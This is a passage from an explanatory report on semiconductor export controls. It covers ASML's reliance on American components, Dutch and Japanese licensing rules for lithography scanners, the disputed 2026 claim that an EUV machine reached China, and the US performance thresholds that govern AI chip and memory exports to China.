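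The de minimis rule compares the value of controlled American parts with the price of the machine, and ASML's accounts suggest that those parts are unlikely to reach 25% of the price of a machine with an average margin. ASML's gross margin in 2025 was 52.8%, so the cost of what it sold came to 47.2% of revenue. At that margin, controlled American parts would have to make up 53% of a machine's cost to reach 25% of its price. The remaining 47% would have to cover Zeiss's optics, every other European and Asian part, and the work in Veldhoven. This calculation isn't proof, because the margin covers services as well as machines and varies from model to model, and modules from ASML's own American plants count at their market value, which may be well above their cost.

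According to the country accounts in the tax report, ASML's American companies recorded €4.6 billion of sales within the group in 2025, equal to about 14% of ASML's total sales. This is only an indication of the American contribution to ASML's machines. It includes research services and some sales between the American companies themselves, neither of which would count as American parts in a machine, and it leaves out everything ASML buys from independent American suppliers.

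An average American share somewhere in the teens would fit both calculations, but this is a guess. The share could be higher in an EUV machine, because its light source is a large and costly module. The controlled American share must be lower than the total American share.

### How ASML came to depend on American technology

American national laboratories did much of the early work on EUV, as did researchers in Japan and Europe. When government funding for the American programme ran out in the mid-1990s, Intel rescued the programme. In 1997 Intel formed a consortium, EUV LLC, with AMD and Motorola, and the members agreed to spend about $250 million on research at the Lawrence Livermore, Lawrence Berkeley and Sandia laboratories. The consortium wanted a prototype, and then a company to turn it into a product.

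Nikon and Canon led the lithography market at the time, but officials and members of Congress objected to giving publicly funded technology to Japanese competitors. ASML was more acceptable, and the Energy Department let it join in 1999 after it promised to set up a research centre and a factory in the United States and to buy a set share of components, reportedly 55%, from American suppliers. That share applied only to machines for American customers. It is a poor guide to how much of an EUV machine is American today, since ASML went on to assemble them in Veldhoven.

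In 2000 ASML agreed to buy its main American competitor, Silicon Valley Group, for about $1.6 billion in shares. Silicon Valley Group was the last big American maker of lithography machines. Its customers included Intel, and its lithography plant was in Wilton, Connecticut. A subsidiary, Tinsley Laboratories, polished precision optics for military and space programmes. The American government's committee on foreign investment held up the deal over security concerns, and let it close in May 2001 after ASML agreed to try to sell Tinsley. The deal left the United States without a big independent lithography maker, though the plant stayed in Connecticut.

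A decade later EUV was behind schedule, mainly because its light sources were far too weak to print wafers at a profitable speed. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to buy up to 23% of ASML between them and to contribute €1.38 billion to its research. ASML then offered €1.95 billion for Cymer, to take direct charge of the EUV source. Cymer also sold lasers to ASML's competitors Nikon and Canon, which had reason to fear losing their supplier, so ASML kept Cymer's ordinary deep-ultraviolet laser business separate. That business is still the only part of the group whose strategic decisions ASML makes in the United States.

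The terms on which American national-security regulators cleared ASML's purchase of Cymer are not public. ASML acknowledges that antitrust and national-security regulators have attached conditions to its acquisitions, but does not list them.

The consortium agreement probably did not give Washington a permanent veto over EUV sales, though some writers have concluded that it did. In 2018 and 2019, after a Chinese chipmaker ordered an EUV machine, American officials lobbied the Dutch government for months to withhold the licence, which they would hardly have needed to do if they could have enforced a veto. Still, the purchases left ASML with important plants in the United States. Cymer is an American company, so it must obey an American export order even if ASML objects.

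### Claiming the machine or withholding a part

The US government can put pressure on ASML in two ways. It can claim legal authority over a finished machine because of the American content or technology in it, or it can stop an American part from leaving the country. These methods depend on different parts and would harm different customers, though people often treat them as the same thing.

The controller chips in a listed scanner would be enough to bring it under the foreign direct product rule even if ASML replaced every Cymer laser with a Japanese one. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute cite Cymer's light sources as a basis for extending the rule to more Dutch machines, but the US government doesn't need Cymer to do that.

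American content has made a legal difference mainly under rules that measure how much of it a machine contains. Van Gerven (2025) recounts in *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* that Washington restricted some of ASML's sales to China before the Dutch government copied the measure. Van Gerven attributes this to the foreign direct product rule, but the American restriction of October 2023 on older immersion machines was formally a change to the de minimis rule, so it depended on American parts. The 25% threshold still matters to ASML because the country exemption does not cover scanners with more American content than that.

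Withholding a part is much cruder. If BIS required a licence to send EUV source modules from San Diego to Veldhoven and then granted none, ASML could finish machines only until its stock ran out. After that it could neither complete new ones nor properly maintain those already in use. But ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, so the customers harmed would be TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and Micron, along with Nvidia, whose chips TSMC makes. A president might threaten this in a quarrel, but carrying it out would damage the American AI industry long before it affected a Chinese fab.

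The lasers in immersion machines are a more practical target. BIS could allow Cymer's lasers to go to Veldhoven only if ASML kept them out of machines for China. It could also block spare parts bound for Chinese fabs, since anything made in San Diego is subject to the EAR wherever it goes. The laser's gas discharge chamber wears out with use, so fabs have to keep buying replacements. The MATCH Act, an American bill on aligning allied controls, includes proposals on components.

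The American government can also slow ASML down without blocking any shipments. Foreign nationals may need an American licence to work with controlled American technology, even inside a laboratory in the United States. ASML reports that these licences have become harder to get in recent years. The company develops its light sources jointly in California and the Netherlands, so a long wait for a licence can delay a new model much as a missing component would.

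### Which American parts could ASML replace?

Gigaphoton, a subsidiary of the Japanese machinery maker Komatsu, is Cymer's main competitor in lasers for lithography. It has supplied lasers for ASML's immersion scanners as well as Nikon's, so ASML would have earlier work to build on if it switched. ASML would first have to confirm that the laser worked with the particular scanner, which requires a stable wavelength, an extremely narrow spectrum and little variation in energy from one pulse to the next.

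The chipmaker then has to run test wafers, measure them and adjust the settings for each critical layer, because a slight difference in the laser's spectrum changes the width of the printed lines. The scanner brings in no revenue in the meantime. There are no reliable published figures for the time or the cost. A few months is a reasonable guess for a laser that ASML has already approved, but a combination that nobody has used before could take a year or more.

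Supply would be the larger obstacle. Fedasiuk and Torres count 129 immersion machines shipped by ASML in 2024, and ASML also sells many dry machines that use lasers. Gigaphoton would have to expand its factory to replace Cymer, and Japan's government would gain the influence over ASML that the US government had lost.

No one sells a substitute for the EUV source. Gigaphoton spent years developing one but never brought it into volume production. ASML shipped its first EUV system for high-volume manufacturing in 2018, five years after it bought Cymer and about two decades after the American consortium began work. Anyone starting again could learn from that experience but would still need many years.

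ASML might do better to move production than to look for another supplier. It owns the designs and already has EUV engineers in Veldhoven. It has also moved some of the manufacturing of Cymer's deep-ultraviolet lasers to South Korea. But to move production of the EUV source, ASML would need American permission to transfer any controlled technology that isn't already in Europe, and specialists who were willing to leave California. Washington could refuse the necessary licences if it saw the move as a way to escape its controls.

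Ordinary components are easier to replace one at a time, but there are many of them. ASML's programme to keep the PAS 5500, a scanner from the early 1990s, in service until at least 2035 gives some idea of the effort. Since the programme started about ten years ago, engineers have had to redesign circuit boards, recover lost documentation and test whether new parts work with old ones. ASML's *6 ingredients of a robust supply chain* describes another case, in which engineers found a second mixture of rare-earth metals for the machines' magnets so that the company could switch between the two. These examples show that ASML can work around a scarce part if it has time, but not that it could replace hundreds at once.

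The times in the table are rough estimates. The German parts are there for comparison.

| Part | Main source | Alternative | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion laser | Cymer, San Diego | Gigaphoton, Japan | Months if already approved, longer for a new combination |
| Core of the EUV source | ASML, San Diego | None | Several years to move, many to develop afresh |
| Mask-handling modules | ASML, Wilton | None outside ASML | Probably years, because ASML would need a new plant and staff |
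| Mask-correction software | ASML, Silicon Valley | Synopsys and Siemens, both with American technology | Months to years for each process |
| Standard electronics | Many suppliers | European or Asian makers for many parts | Months to years for each redesign |
| EUV drive laser | Trumpf, Germany | None in volume production | Years |
| EUV optics | Zeiss, Germany | None | Many years |

ASML has little legal reason to replace its American parts. A scanner without them would be safe from an American embargo on components, but if it was one of the listed tools, the chips inside it would almost certainly keep it under the foreign direct product rule. ASML would gain more from replacing the parts in less advanced machines, which the rule mostly doesn't cover unless the buyer is a restricted fab.

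Moving final assembly out of Europe could worsen ASML's legal position. IO+'s *ASML supply chain shifts towards Asia* relays a Dutch newspaper's report that ASML plans to assemble some dry machines in Southeast Asia, and that suppliers are moving to Malaysia and Singapore. Neither country is on the American list of exempted countries, but dry machines fall outside the controlled tiers of scanners, so ASML can build them there with less legal risk than immersion machines.

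### ASM International and other European toolmakers

ASM International is smaller than ASML but in some respects more exposed to American law. It is headquartered in Almere, near Amsterdam, and does a good deal of research in Arizona, but it builds most of its deposition machines in Singapore and South Korea. Neither country is on the list of exempted countries, so ASM can need an American licence to ship an advanced tool from either one to China.

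In October 2022, ASM estimated that the new American controls would affect more than 40% of its sales in China, while ASML expected little direct effect on its own. The United States also depends less on ASM than on ASML, because Applied Materials and Lam Research compete with ASM in deposition, while ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines.

Other European companies have different weak points. BE Semiconductor Industries, a Dutch maker of packaging equipment known as Besi, manufactures mainly in Malaysia and works closely with Applied Materials, which bought 9% of its shares in 2025. For Aixtron, a German maker of deposition tools, the weak point was a small American subsidiary. In 2016 President Obama blocked a Chinese investor from acquiring that subsidiary, and the bid for the whole company collapsed.

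Zeiss and Trumpf have more leverage over ASML than any of these companies do. According to heise online's *Lithography systems*, ASML can raise output only gradually because it depends on suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf. A German export restriction on mirrors or drive lasers would stop EUV production as surely as an American restriction on the light source.

### What American chipmakers need from ASML

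No American company makes a lithography machine for leading-edge chips. Intel uses EUV in Arizona for its most advanced process. It was also the first customer for the high-aperture EUV machines, which it installed in Oregon. TSMC's plant in Arizona also needs EUV. Micron has begun using EUV in Asia to make its newest memory chips, and will need it for the advanced memory it plans to make in Idaho and New York. Bits&Chips, van Gerven's Dutch magazine, reported in October 2026 that Terafab, Elon Musk's chip-plant project, would receive its first EUV machine in mid-2027.

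These plants need ASML long after they have bought their machines, because parts of an EUV machine wear out and its mirrors get dirty. ASML has offices in Chandler, Arizona, and Hillsboro, Oregon, close to Intel's main fabs, and formally opened a training academy in Phoenix in 2025. Without ASML's engineers, spare parts and software, a fab would start losing output within weeks or months. That would hurt American toolmakers too, because a chipmaker that can't get scanners has little use for more etching machines from Lam Research.

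The American government has looked for ways out of this dependence. eeNews Europe's *ASML targeted in latest round of US tariffs* describes a trade investigation in which the Commerce Department asked which kinds of chips manufacturers could produce using only American equipment. No leading-edge chips can be made that way, so a tariff on scanners would fall mostly on American fabs, or on ASML if it could not pass on the cost. In 2025 ASML paid €300 million in customs duties worldwide, €236 million of it in the United States, where it also claimed tax credits for investment in chip equipment.

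New American companies are trying to compete with parts of ASML's technology. Substrate, in San Francisco, wants to print chips with X-rays. The US government has backed xLight, a Californian company developing a particle accelerator to produce EUV light. But xLight is designing its light source for ASML's scanners, so its success would make ASML's machines more American without giving the United States a scanner of its own.

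In theory, this gives Europe considerable leverage. The Dutch government could refuse or delay licences for machines and spare parts, and a 2023 EU law lets the bloc restrict exports in response to economic coercion. But using that power would hurt Europe too. The United States bought €4.1 billion of goods and services from ASML in 2025, about an eighth of the company's sales, and Washington could retaliate by withholding the EUV source. European countries also rely on American weapons, energy and cloud computing, so the dispute would spread beyond the chip industry.

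The leverage is more useful for resisting American demands. Van Gerven reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, threatened in June 2025 to act alone if allies did not tighten theirs. The Dutch government has reason to take seriously a threat to claim authority over more machines bound for China, because the United States could do that with a new rule. It has less reason to fear a complete embargo on parts for ASML, because that would also stop EUV deliveries to Arizona. The Dutch government therefore has some room to bargain over which machines it controls and whether ASML may service them, but not enough to ignore the United States.

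## What do the Netherlands and Japan control themselves?

The Dutch government requires an export licence for every EUV machine and most immersion scanners that leave the European Union, whoever the buyer is. It has never let an EUV machine go to China. Japan requires licences for 23 categories of chipmaking equipment, including Nikon's immersion scanners. Both governments decide on licences case by case, and neither has a law banning sales to China. ASML's engineers still maintain immersion machines in Chinese fabs.

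### From one expired licence to three sets of controls

The Netherlands keeps EUV machines out of China by refusing export licences, which it could do under existing law. The machines were already on the list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty countries agree which civilian goods with military uses should need a licence to export, and the EU copies that list into its own law. ASML had a Dutch licence for the machine that its Chinese customer ordered in 2018, but after months of American lobbying, the government did not renew it when it expired in 2019. The refusal has remained a matter of policy, so a minister could approve an EUV sale without changing any rule.

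Immersion scanners were harder to control because the Wassenaar list did not cover them. Every member has to agree to a change in the list, and Russia is a member, so adding items became nearly impossible after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The American controls of October 2022 did not affect most of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales, so the United States pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to act under their own laws.

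American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in late January 2023 but have never published it. The Dutch part became public in March, when trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher wrote to parliament, according to a Financial Times story relayed by TechYes. Outsiders can only infer what each government promised from the rules it wrote afterwards. Schreinemacher presented the Dutch rules as a national-security decision, while DutchNews.nl's *ASML facing stricter controls on exports to China from September* (2023) described them as the outcome of negotiations with the United States. American pressure almost certainly determined the timing, but it is hard to say whether the Dutch would have acted on their own a few years later.

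### Japan's 23 categories

Japan's rules came into force first, on 23 July 2023. Its economy ministry, METI, added controls on eleven categories of deposition equipment, four of lithography, three each of etching and cleaning, and one each of heat treatment and inspection. The range of equipment reflects what Japanese companies make. Tokyo Electron sells machines for several of these steps, Screen specialises in cleaning, and Lasertec builds the machines that inspect EUV masks.

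Japanese exporters can use simpler general licences for sales to 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, but need individual approval for sales to China. METI said the rules weren't aimed at any particular country. It doesn't publish its licensing decisions, so nobody outside the ministry can tell how often it blocks sales to China.

Japan's controls affected the most advanced chipmaking equipment. They did not cover older equipment, and sales of it to Chinese fabs boomed. In early 2024, about half of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment went to China.

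### Which scanners the Dutch order covered

The Dutch order, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), took effect on 1 September 2023. It forbids companies to export the listed equipment from the Netherlands without a licence from the trade minister. A deep-ultraviolet scanner falls under the order if it meets both a resolution condition and an overlay condition.

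To be covered by the order, a machine must have a resolution of 45 nanometres or less, calculated with the Rayleigh formula using a constant, k1, of 0.25. This covers an immersion machine, at about 36 nanometres, but not a dry machine with an aperture of 0.93, at 52 nanometres. Immersion machines had escaped control because the Wassenaar list, which has the same 45-nanometre limit, uses a k1 of 0.35, which gives them a resolution of 50 nanometres.

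The overlay condition separates newer immersion machines from older ones. In 2023 the limit was 1.50 nanometres, measured between two layers printed by the same machine. ASML's NXT:2000i and its successors were within that limit, but the NXT:1980Di was just outside it at 1.6 nanometres.

The order also affected companies other than ASML. It listed pellicles, the thin films that keep dust off an EUV mask, and three kinds of deposition equipment, including the atomic-layer machines in which ASM International specialises. The government expected 24 licence applications at first and then about 20 a year. One licence can cover several machines, so these figures are a poor guide to how many scanners the government expected to be exported.

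ASML already had licences for deliveries in 2023, but it warned Chinese customers not to expect the NXT:2000 series from 2024, according to teiss' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. The government would apply the licence requirement case by case, but to those customers it looked much like a ban.

On 1 January 2024, ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence to export the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, affecting a small number of customers in China. Bloomberg reported that American officials had asked ASML to cancel some of these shipments before the end of 2023.

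The order lets the minister revoke a licence if it rests on false information, if the exporter has broken its conditions, or if foreign and security policy calls for it. Nobody publicly accused ASML of giving false information or breaking the conditions, so policy is the most likely ground. Chinese fabs also learned from the episode that a Dutch licence can be revoked after they have ordered a machine but before it is delivered.

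### Why The Hague listed the older scanners too

The Dutch order did not cover ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i scanners. In an October 2023 rule, the United States claimed authority over such scanners if they contained any controlled American part and were going to a fab for advanced logic chips. ASML therefore needed American permission to ship Dutch machines from the Netherlands to those fabs. Members of the Dutch parliament complained that the country's "economic jewels are being thrown away", the news site Domino Theory reported.

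The American rule stops applying to a type of scanner once the exporting country also controls it, as Japan already did. The Dutch government could either leave export decisions to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) or add the machines to its own control list and make those decisions itself.

The Dutch government added immersion scanners with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, along with their software and technology, to its export controls (Staatscourant, *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp*, 2024). It published the amendment on 6 September 2024 and brought it into force the next day. ASML (2024) announced that it would from then on apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one for licences to export its 1970i and 1980i scanners.

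Listing the machines did not oblige the Dutch government to refuse any sales, or to refuse the same ones BIS would have refused. The United States gave up a direct veto over these models in exchange for a Dutch control whose strictness it could influence but not decide. It kept some leverage, because BIS can write a new rule if it dislikes Dutch decisions.

The Dutch control is also formally wider than the American one. It applies to every buyer outside the EU, including a fab in Taiwan or a Chinese maker of older chips, while the American rule concerned only scanners for advanced logic production.

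Reinette Klever, who had succeeded Schreinemacher, cited security and said technological advances had made these machines riskier to export, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Netherlands Expands Chip Equipment Controls; ASML Expects No Impact*. ASML called the amendment a technical change. China's commerce ministry attributed it to American coercion, according to Bits&Chips' *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules*. The complaint has some merit, since the Dutch entry covered a class of machine that the US government had singled out a year earlier. But the amendment also gave the Dutch government back a decision that the US government had taken from it.

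### The additions of 2025

The government extended its list again from 1 April 2025, this time mostly beyond scanners. According to Reuters, the trade ministry described the technologies as "very limited" in number, and ASML expected no additional effect on its forecasts. The additions in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) nonetheless include several things a fab needs for multi-patterning:

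- instruments that measure overlay to within 0.5 nanometres, if they fit into the photoresist equipment or switch wavelength quickly
- certain inspection systems that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller
- software that corrects mask patterns for deep-ultraviolet printing
- equipment that raises a controlled scanner's output by at least 1%.

The last entry covers upgrades to machines that customers already own. On an NXT:1980Di that prints 275 wafers an hour, a 1% increase is fewer than three extra wafers an hour, so even a modest speed upgrade needs a licence. The government also added more deposition and cleaning tools.

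After the European Commission added part of the Dutch control list to the EU's common list, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) adjusted the Dutch list to match from 15 November 2025. The EU list now includes immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, so every member state must require export licences for them and a Dutch minister can't drop the requirement alone.

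The 1970i and 1980i scanners stayed on the Dutch list. A minister could remove them with another order, but the American claim of October 2023 would then apply again. The Dutch government therefore has a strong reason to keep them on its list even if it wants to approve most sales.

### How a licence application works

The EU's regulation on dual-use exports, Regulation 2021/821, requires licences to export anything on its common list. Article 9 lets member states add items for reasons of public security or human rights. The Dutch Strategic Goods Decree gives that power to the trade minister, who uses it by issuing an order, without a vote in parliament. Since April 2025 the order has also been based on the Strategic Services Act, which covers, among other things, sending software and technical knowledge abroad electronically.

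Article 9 doesn't let a government restrict exports to protect its own industry. The Dutch explanatory notes, which do not mention AI, therefore justify the controls by citing advanced weapons and the Netherlands' exceptional position in the chip supply chain.

The exporter applies to Dutch Customs for a licence and names the final destination, the recipient and the end user. Customs can also ask for the sales contract, technical specifications and a statement of what the buyer will use the machine for. Officials consider Dutch foreign and security policy, the intended use and the risk that the machine will end up with someone else. They can attach conditions, for instance to make sure the machine arrives at the stated fab and continues to be used for the stated purpose.

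No published Dutch rule contains a presumption of denial like the American one. In *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) said it would assess each application separately and that the measure was "not an export ban". This approach gives officials a good deal of discretion and makes their decisions hard for outsiders to check. It can still lead to refusals, as it has for EUV machines.

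Shipments within the EU need no licence under the order, so in theory a 1980i could go to another member state and leave Europe from there. Other governments may apply the Dutch list to exports from their own territory. According to a parliamentary paper on Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government doubted that they would all do so at once, since few countries have such equipment. The gap is probably small in practice, because ASML delivers most new scanners from Veldhoven and a machine of that size is hard to reroute without its maker's help.

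### What ASML can still sell and repair in China

Dry scanners and the oldest immersion machines need no Dutch licence. The NXT:1965i appears to be the newest immersion model that is exempt. In April 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, called this a loophole and asked the American secretary of state to press the Dutch about it. He wanted them to treat the 1965i at least as strictly as the more capable 1980i. ASML planned to start shipping the 1965i to China by the end of 2026, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026).

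The most likely explanation is that ASML specifies an overlay just above 2.40 nanometres for this scanner. Any fixed limit leaves some machine just outside it, and a fab can do a lot with a scanner whose overlay exceeds the limit by a tenth of a nanometre.

Whether a scanner on the list gets an export licence depends largely on the buyer. The Netherlands has no public list of Chinese chipmakers like the American Entity List, so its officials assess each fab. When BIS restricted more Chinese fabs in December 2024, ASML (2024) told investors that its immersion sales to those sites could also fall if the Dutch authorities made a similar security assessment. The Dutch have not published the result of any such assessment. Fabs that make older chips and are outside the American restrictions have the best chance of a licence for a 1980i.

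Dutch control also depends heavily on the item. Techzine's *ASML supplied essential component to military institute in China* described an investigation that found ASML had sold a component to a Chinese military institute in 2024. The ministry replied that a machine needs all its components but not all of them are strategic, and goods outside the licensing rules can be exported freely. The government can require a licence for an unlisted item in special cases, such as a suspected link to weapons of mass destruction, but it must first know about the sale.

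Servicing is the largest activity that remains open. The Dutch list covers parts specially designed for a controlled scanner, software specially designed for its use, and the technology required for that use. EU law counts maintenance and repair as "use". In September 2024 the Dutch government clarified that the controls extended to spare parts and software updates for restricted equipment, Domino Theory reported. ASML therefore needs a licence to send a specially designed lens mount for a 1980i to China, but not an ordinary cable that fits many machines. The order does not prohibit an engineer's visit, but the knowledge the engineer passes on may need a licence.

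These controls apply when something leaves the EU. A part already in an ASML warehouse in China can go into a scanner without a new Dutch licence, unless a condition of the original licence forbids it. American-made parts remain subject to the EAR even in China.

The US government wanted the Dutch to go further and ban all servicing of machines at advanced fabs. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, objected that if a company stops servicing its machines, it no longer knows where they are or what their owners use them for. His argument has some merit, but servicing also keeps the machines working.

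In mid-2026 ASML was still supporting machines in China. The US MATCH Act would restrict service, parts and software for the hundreds of DUV machines there, according to *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* (The Economist, July 2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the bill went "far, far too far", according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). The Dutch government doesn't publish service licences, so it is unclear how much support the most advanced Chinese fabs still receive.

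The table compares the two countries' rules for a sale to China. The American column applies to new machines that ASML ships from the Netherlands with less than 25% controlled American content.

| | Dutch rules | American rules |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Licence required; none has gone to China | Subject to the EAR, but exempt from the US licence |
| Immersion, overlay of 1.50 nm or less | Licence required under the EU list | Subject to the EAR, but exempt from the US licence |
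| Immersion, overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | Licence required under the Dutch list | Subject to the EAR only for certain fabs; no US licence |
| Older immersion and dry machines | No licence | Mostly outside the EAR |
| Restricted buyers | No public list; officials judge each end user | Entity List, plus rules on advanced fabs |
| Standard for deciding | Case by case | Generally a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned advanced fabs |
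| Spare parts | Licence if specially designed for a listed scanner | American-made parts covered wherever they are |
| People | No general counterpart to the US-person rule | Licence for US persons, except individuals working for companies such as ASML |
| Transfers inside China | Not covered, unless a licence condition applies | Can require a licence |

The exemption for top-tier scanners is less certain if the buyer is on the Entity List. Otherwise, Dutch rules govern nearly everything about a new scanner until it leaves Europe, while American rules have more to do with what happens to it afterwards.

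### Is there an EUV machine in China?

In June 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives in a series of meetings that the US government believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. Bloomberg reported the meetings on 19 June. According to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026), ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any component, module or equipment specially designed for one. American officials who spoke anonymously accused ASML of exporting EUV-related equipment and of not acting in good faith, but declined to provide evidence, saying it was sensitive.

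A complete EUV machine would be very hard to smuggle. It weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in large cargo planes and needs lengthy installation and calibration. Liu (2026) recounts in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that some industry observers ridiculed the idea for these reasons. The Economist reported that ASML told American officials it knew the location of all 340 EUV machines it had produced, including 26 decommissioned ones. ASML monitors the machines online and says only its own staff can move them. These assurances rely on ASML's records, which no outside body has publicly checked, but a missing machine would also mean that a customer such as TSMC or Samsung had lost it or kept quiet about it.

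ASML's denial covers what ASML itself shipped and parts designed specially for EUV machines. It could still be true if a supplier or reseller sent a component to China, and some of the experts cited by The Economist think this may have happened. Others suspect the dispute is really about ASML's DUV business in China. American intelligence might also have picked up signs of China's own EUV prototype, which former ASML engineers reportedly built in Shenzhen, though nobody has shown that this is the source of the claim.

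The Dutch government has defended its own controls but has not fully ruled out the allegation. Sjoerdsma called the controls "incredibly robust" on the day the story broke, according to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma heeft vertrouwen in toezicht op export chiptechnologie* (2026), and told The Economist on 2 July that the government was not investigating. A foreign ministry memo of 3 July, *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2026), called the reports rumours. A week later, in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament that the authorities saw no reason for enforcement action at that point, but would not say whether the United States had shared any evidence.

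The American government had made no evidence public by then, and none seems to have come out since. People briefed on the claim described it to The Economist as "unverified" yet "not unfounded", which doesn't show how likely it is to be true. A whole ASML machine at work in China looks very unlikely. Stray components are plausible, but their presence there is just as unproven.

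## How do the controls on AI chips work, and why do they need the controls on tools?

The United States requires a licence to send an AI chip to China if the chip's computing power exceeds set limits, even if it was made in Taiwan. Nvidia can't currently sell its Blackwell chips to China, but since January 2026 it has been able to apply for licences to sell the older H200. Chinese companies have also got restricted computing power by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and having TSMC make them under another company's name. If they can't get chips in these ways, they can try to make them in China, but they need the machines that the tool controls restrict.

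### How BIS measures a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). BIS takes the highest speed a chip can reach in theory and multiplies it by the length of the numbers it works on:

**TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation**

Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. It runs at half that speed on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Manufacturers often advertise speeds twice as high, but BIS doesn't count those, because a chip reaches them only if it can skip zeros in the data.

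A limit on TPP alone would let a buyer combine many small chips, each just below it. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres. A data-centre chip needs a licence for China if it meets any of these conditions:

- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
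- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as gaming processors, face only the 4,800 limit.

Nvidia designed the H20 to meet none of the four conditions for requiring a licence, keeping the H100's large die but reducing its performance. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368. Its die covers about 814 square millimetres, for a performance density of 2.9. A chip with the same performance on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have required a licence.

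TPP doesn't measure memory performance, which is a serious gap. When a language model generates text, the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP but faster memory, so it can generate text about as quickly, though it is far worse for training.

| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | TPP | Density | Memory speed (GB per second) |
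|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 (8-bit) | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 624 (8-bit) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 (16-bit) | 12,032 | about 9 | 3,200 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 4,500 (8-bit) | about 36,000 | about 22 | 8,000 |

Huawei's Ascend 910C joins two dies in one package and reaches about three quarters of the H100's TPP. The Ascend 950PR, which Huawei announced for 2026, is meant mainly for running models. Its advertised 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second give a TPP of 8,000. If Nvidia made either chip, it would need a licence to sell that chip to China.

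### Chips from Taiwan and memory from South Korea

Export law treats the chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan as foreign-made. The advanced computing FDP rule, in § 734.9(h), brings them under the EAR if they exceed the performance thresholds, because TSMC's factories use machines developed with American technology.

The rule also applies when a Chinese company designs its own processor and asks TSMC to make it. If the processor exceeds the thresholds, TSMC needs an American licence to deliver it. BIS restricted some designers further in October 2023, when it put 13 Chinese organisations involved in advanced chips on the Entity List under another FDP rule, which can also cover less powerful products.

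TSMC has no exemption for AI chips bound for China like the one that covers ASML's shipments from the Netherlands. The United States therefore has more direct control over TSMC's exports than over ASML's.

In theory the FDP rule also covers chips that SMIC makes for Huawei in China, because SMIC uses American equipment. BIS warned in May 2025 that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American rules. The warning may deter a buyer in Malaysia or the Gulf, but it won't stop a Chinese one.

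High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has had its own control since December 2024. Friedman and O'Casey (2024), in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, explain that it covers any stack that moves more than 2 gigabytes a second for each square millimetre of its area. Every type then in production exceeded that limit. A stack of HBM2E, from around 2020, moves about 460 gigabytes a second and covers roughly 110 square millimetres, so it moves about 4.2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. BIS limited speed per unit of area because a limit on the speed of a whole stack would have let chipmakers use more, smaller stacks.

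The advanced computing FDP rule also covers the HBM that SK Hynix and Samsung make in South Korea. BIS presumes it will deny a license when the customer is a Chinese company, but generally approves sales to a foreign company's operations in China. The control matters because Chinese AI chips have relied heavily on imported HBM.

The control on high-bandwidth memory doesn't apply to memory that is already part of a processor, which BIS judges by the processor's performance. An H200 sold to China therefore includes six stacks of memory that a Chinese chipmaker could not buy separately.

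### From the A100 to the H200

The October 2022 rules applied only to chips that reached both 4,800 on the measure BIS later named TPP and 600 gigabytes a second in the links between chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. These had the same computing power as the originals, and Chinese companies could buy them for about a year.

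In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on links and introduced one on performance density, which covered both chips. It also extended the licence requirement to more than forty countries, to make it harder to route chips through third countries. Nvidia responded with the H20.

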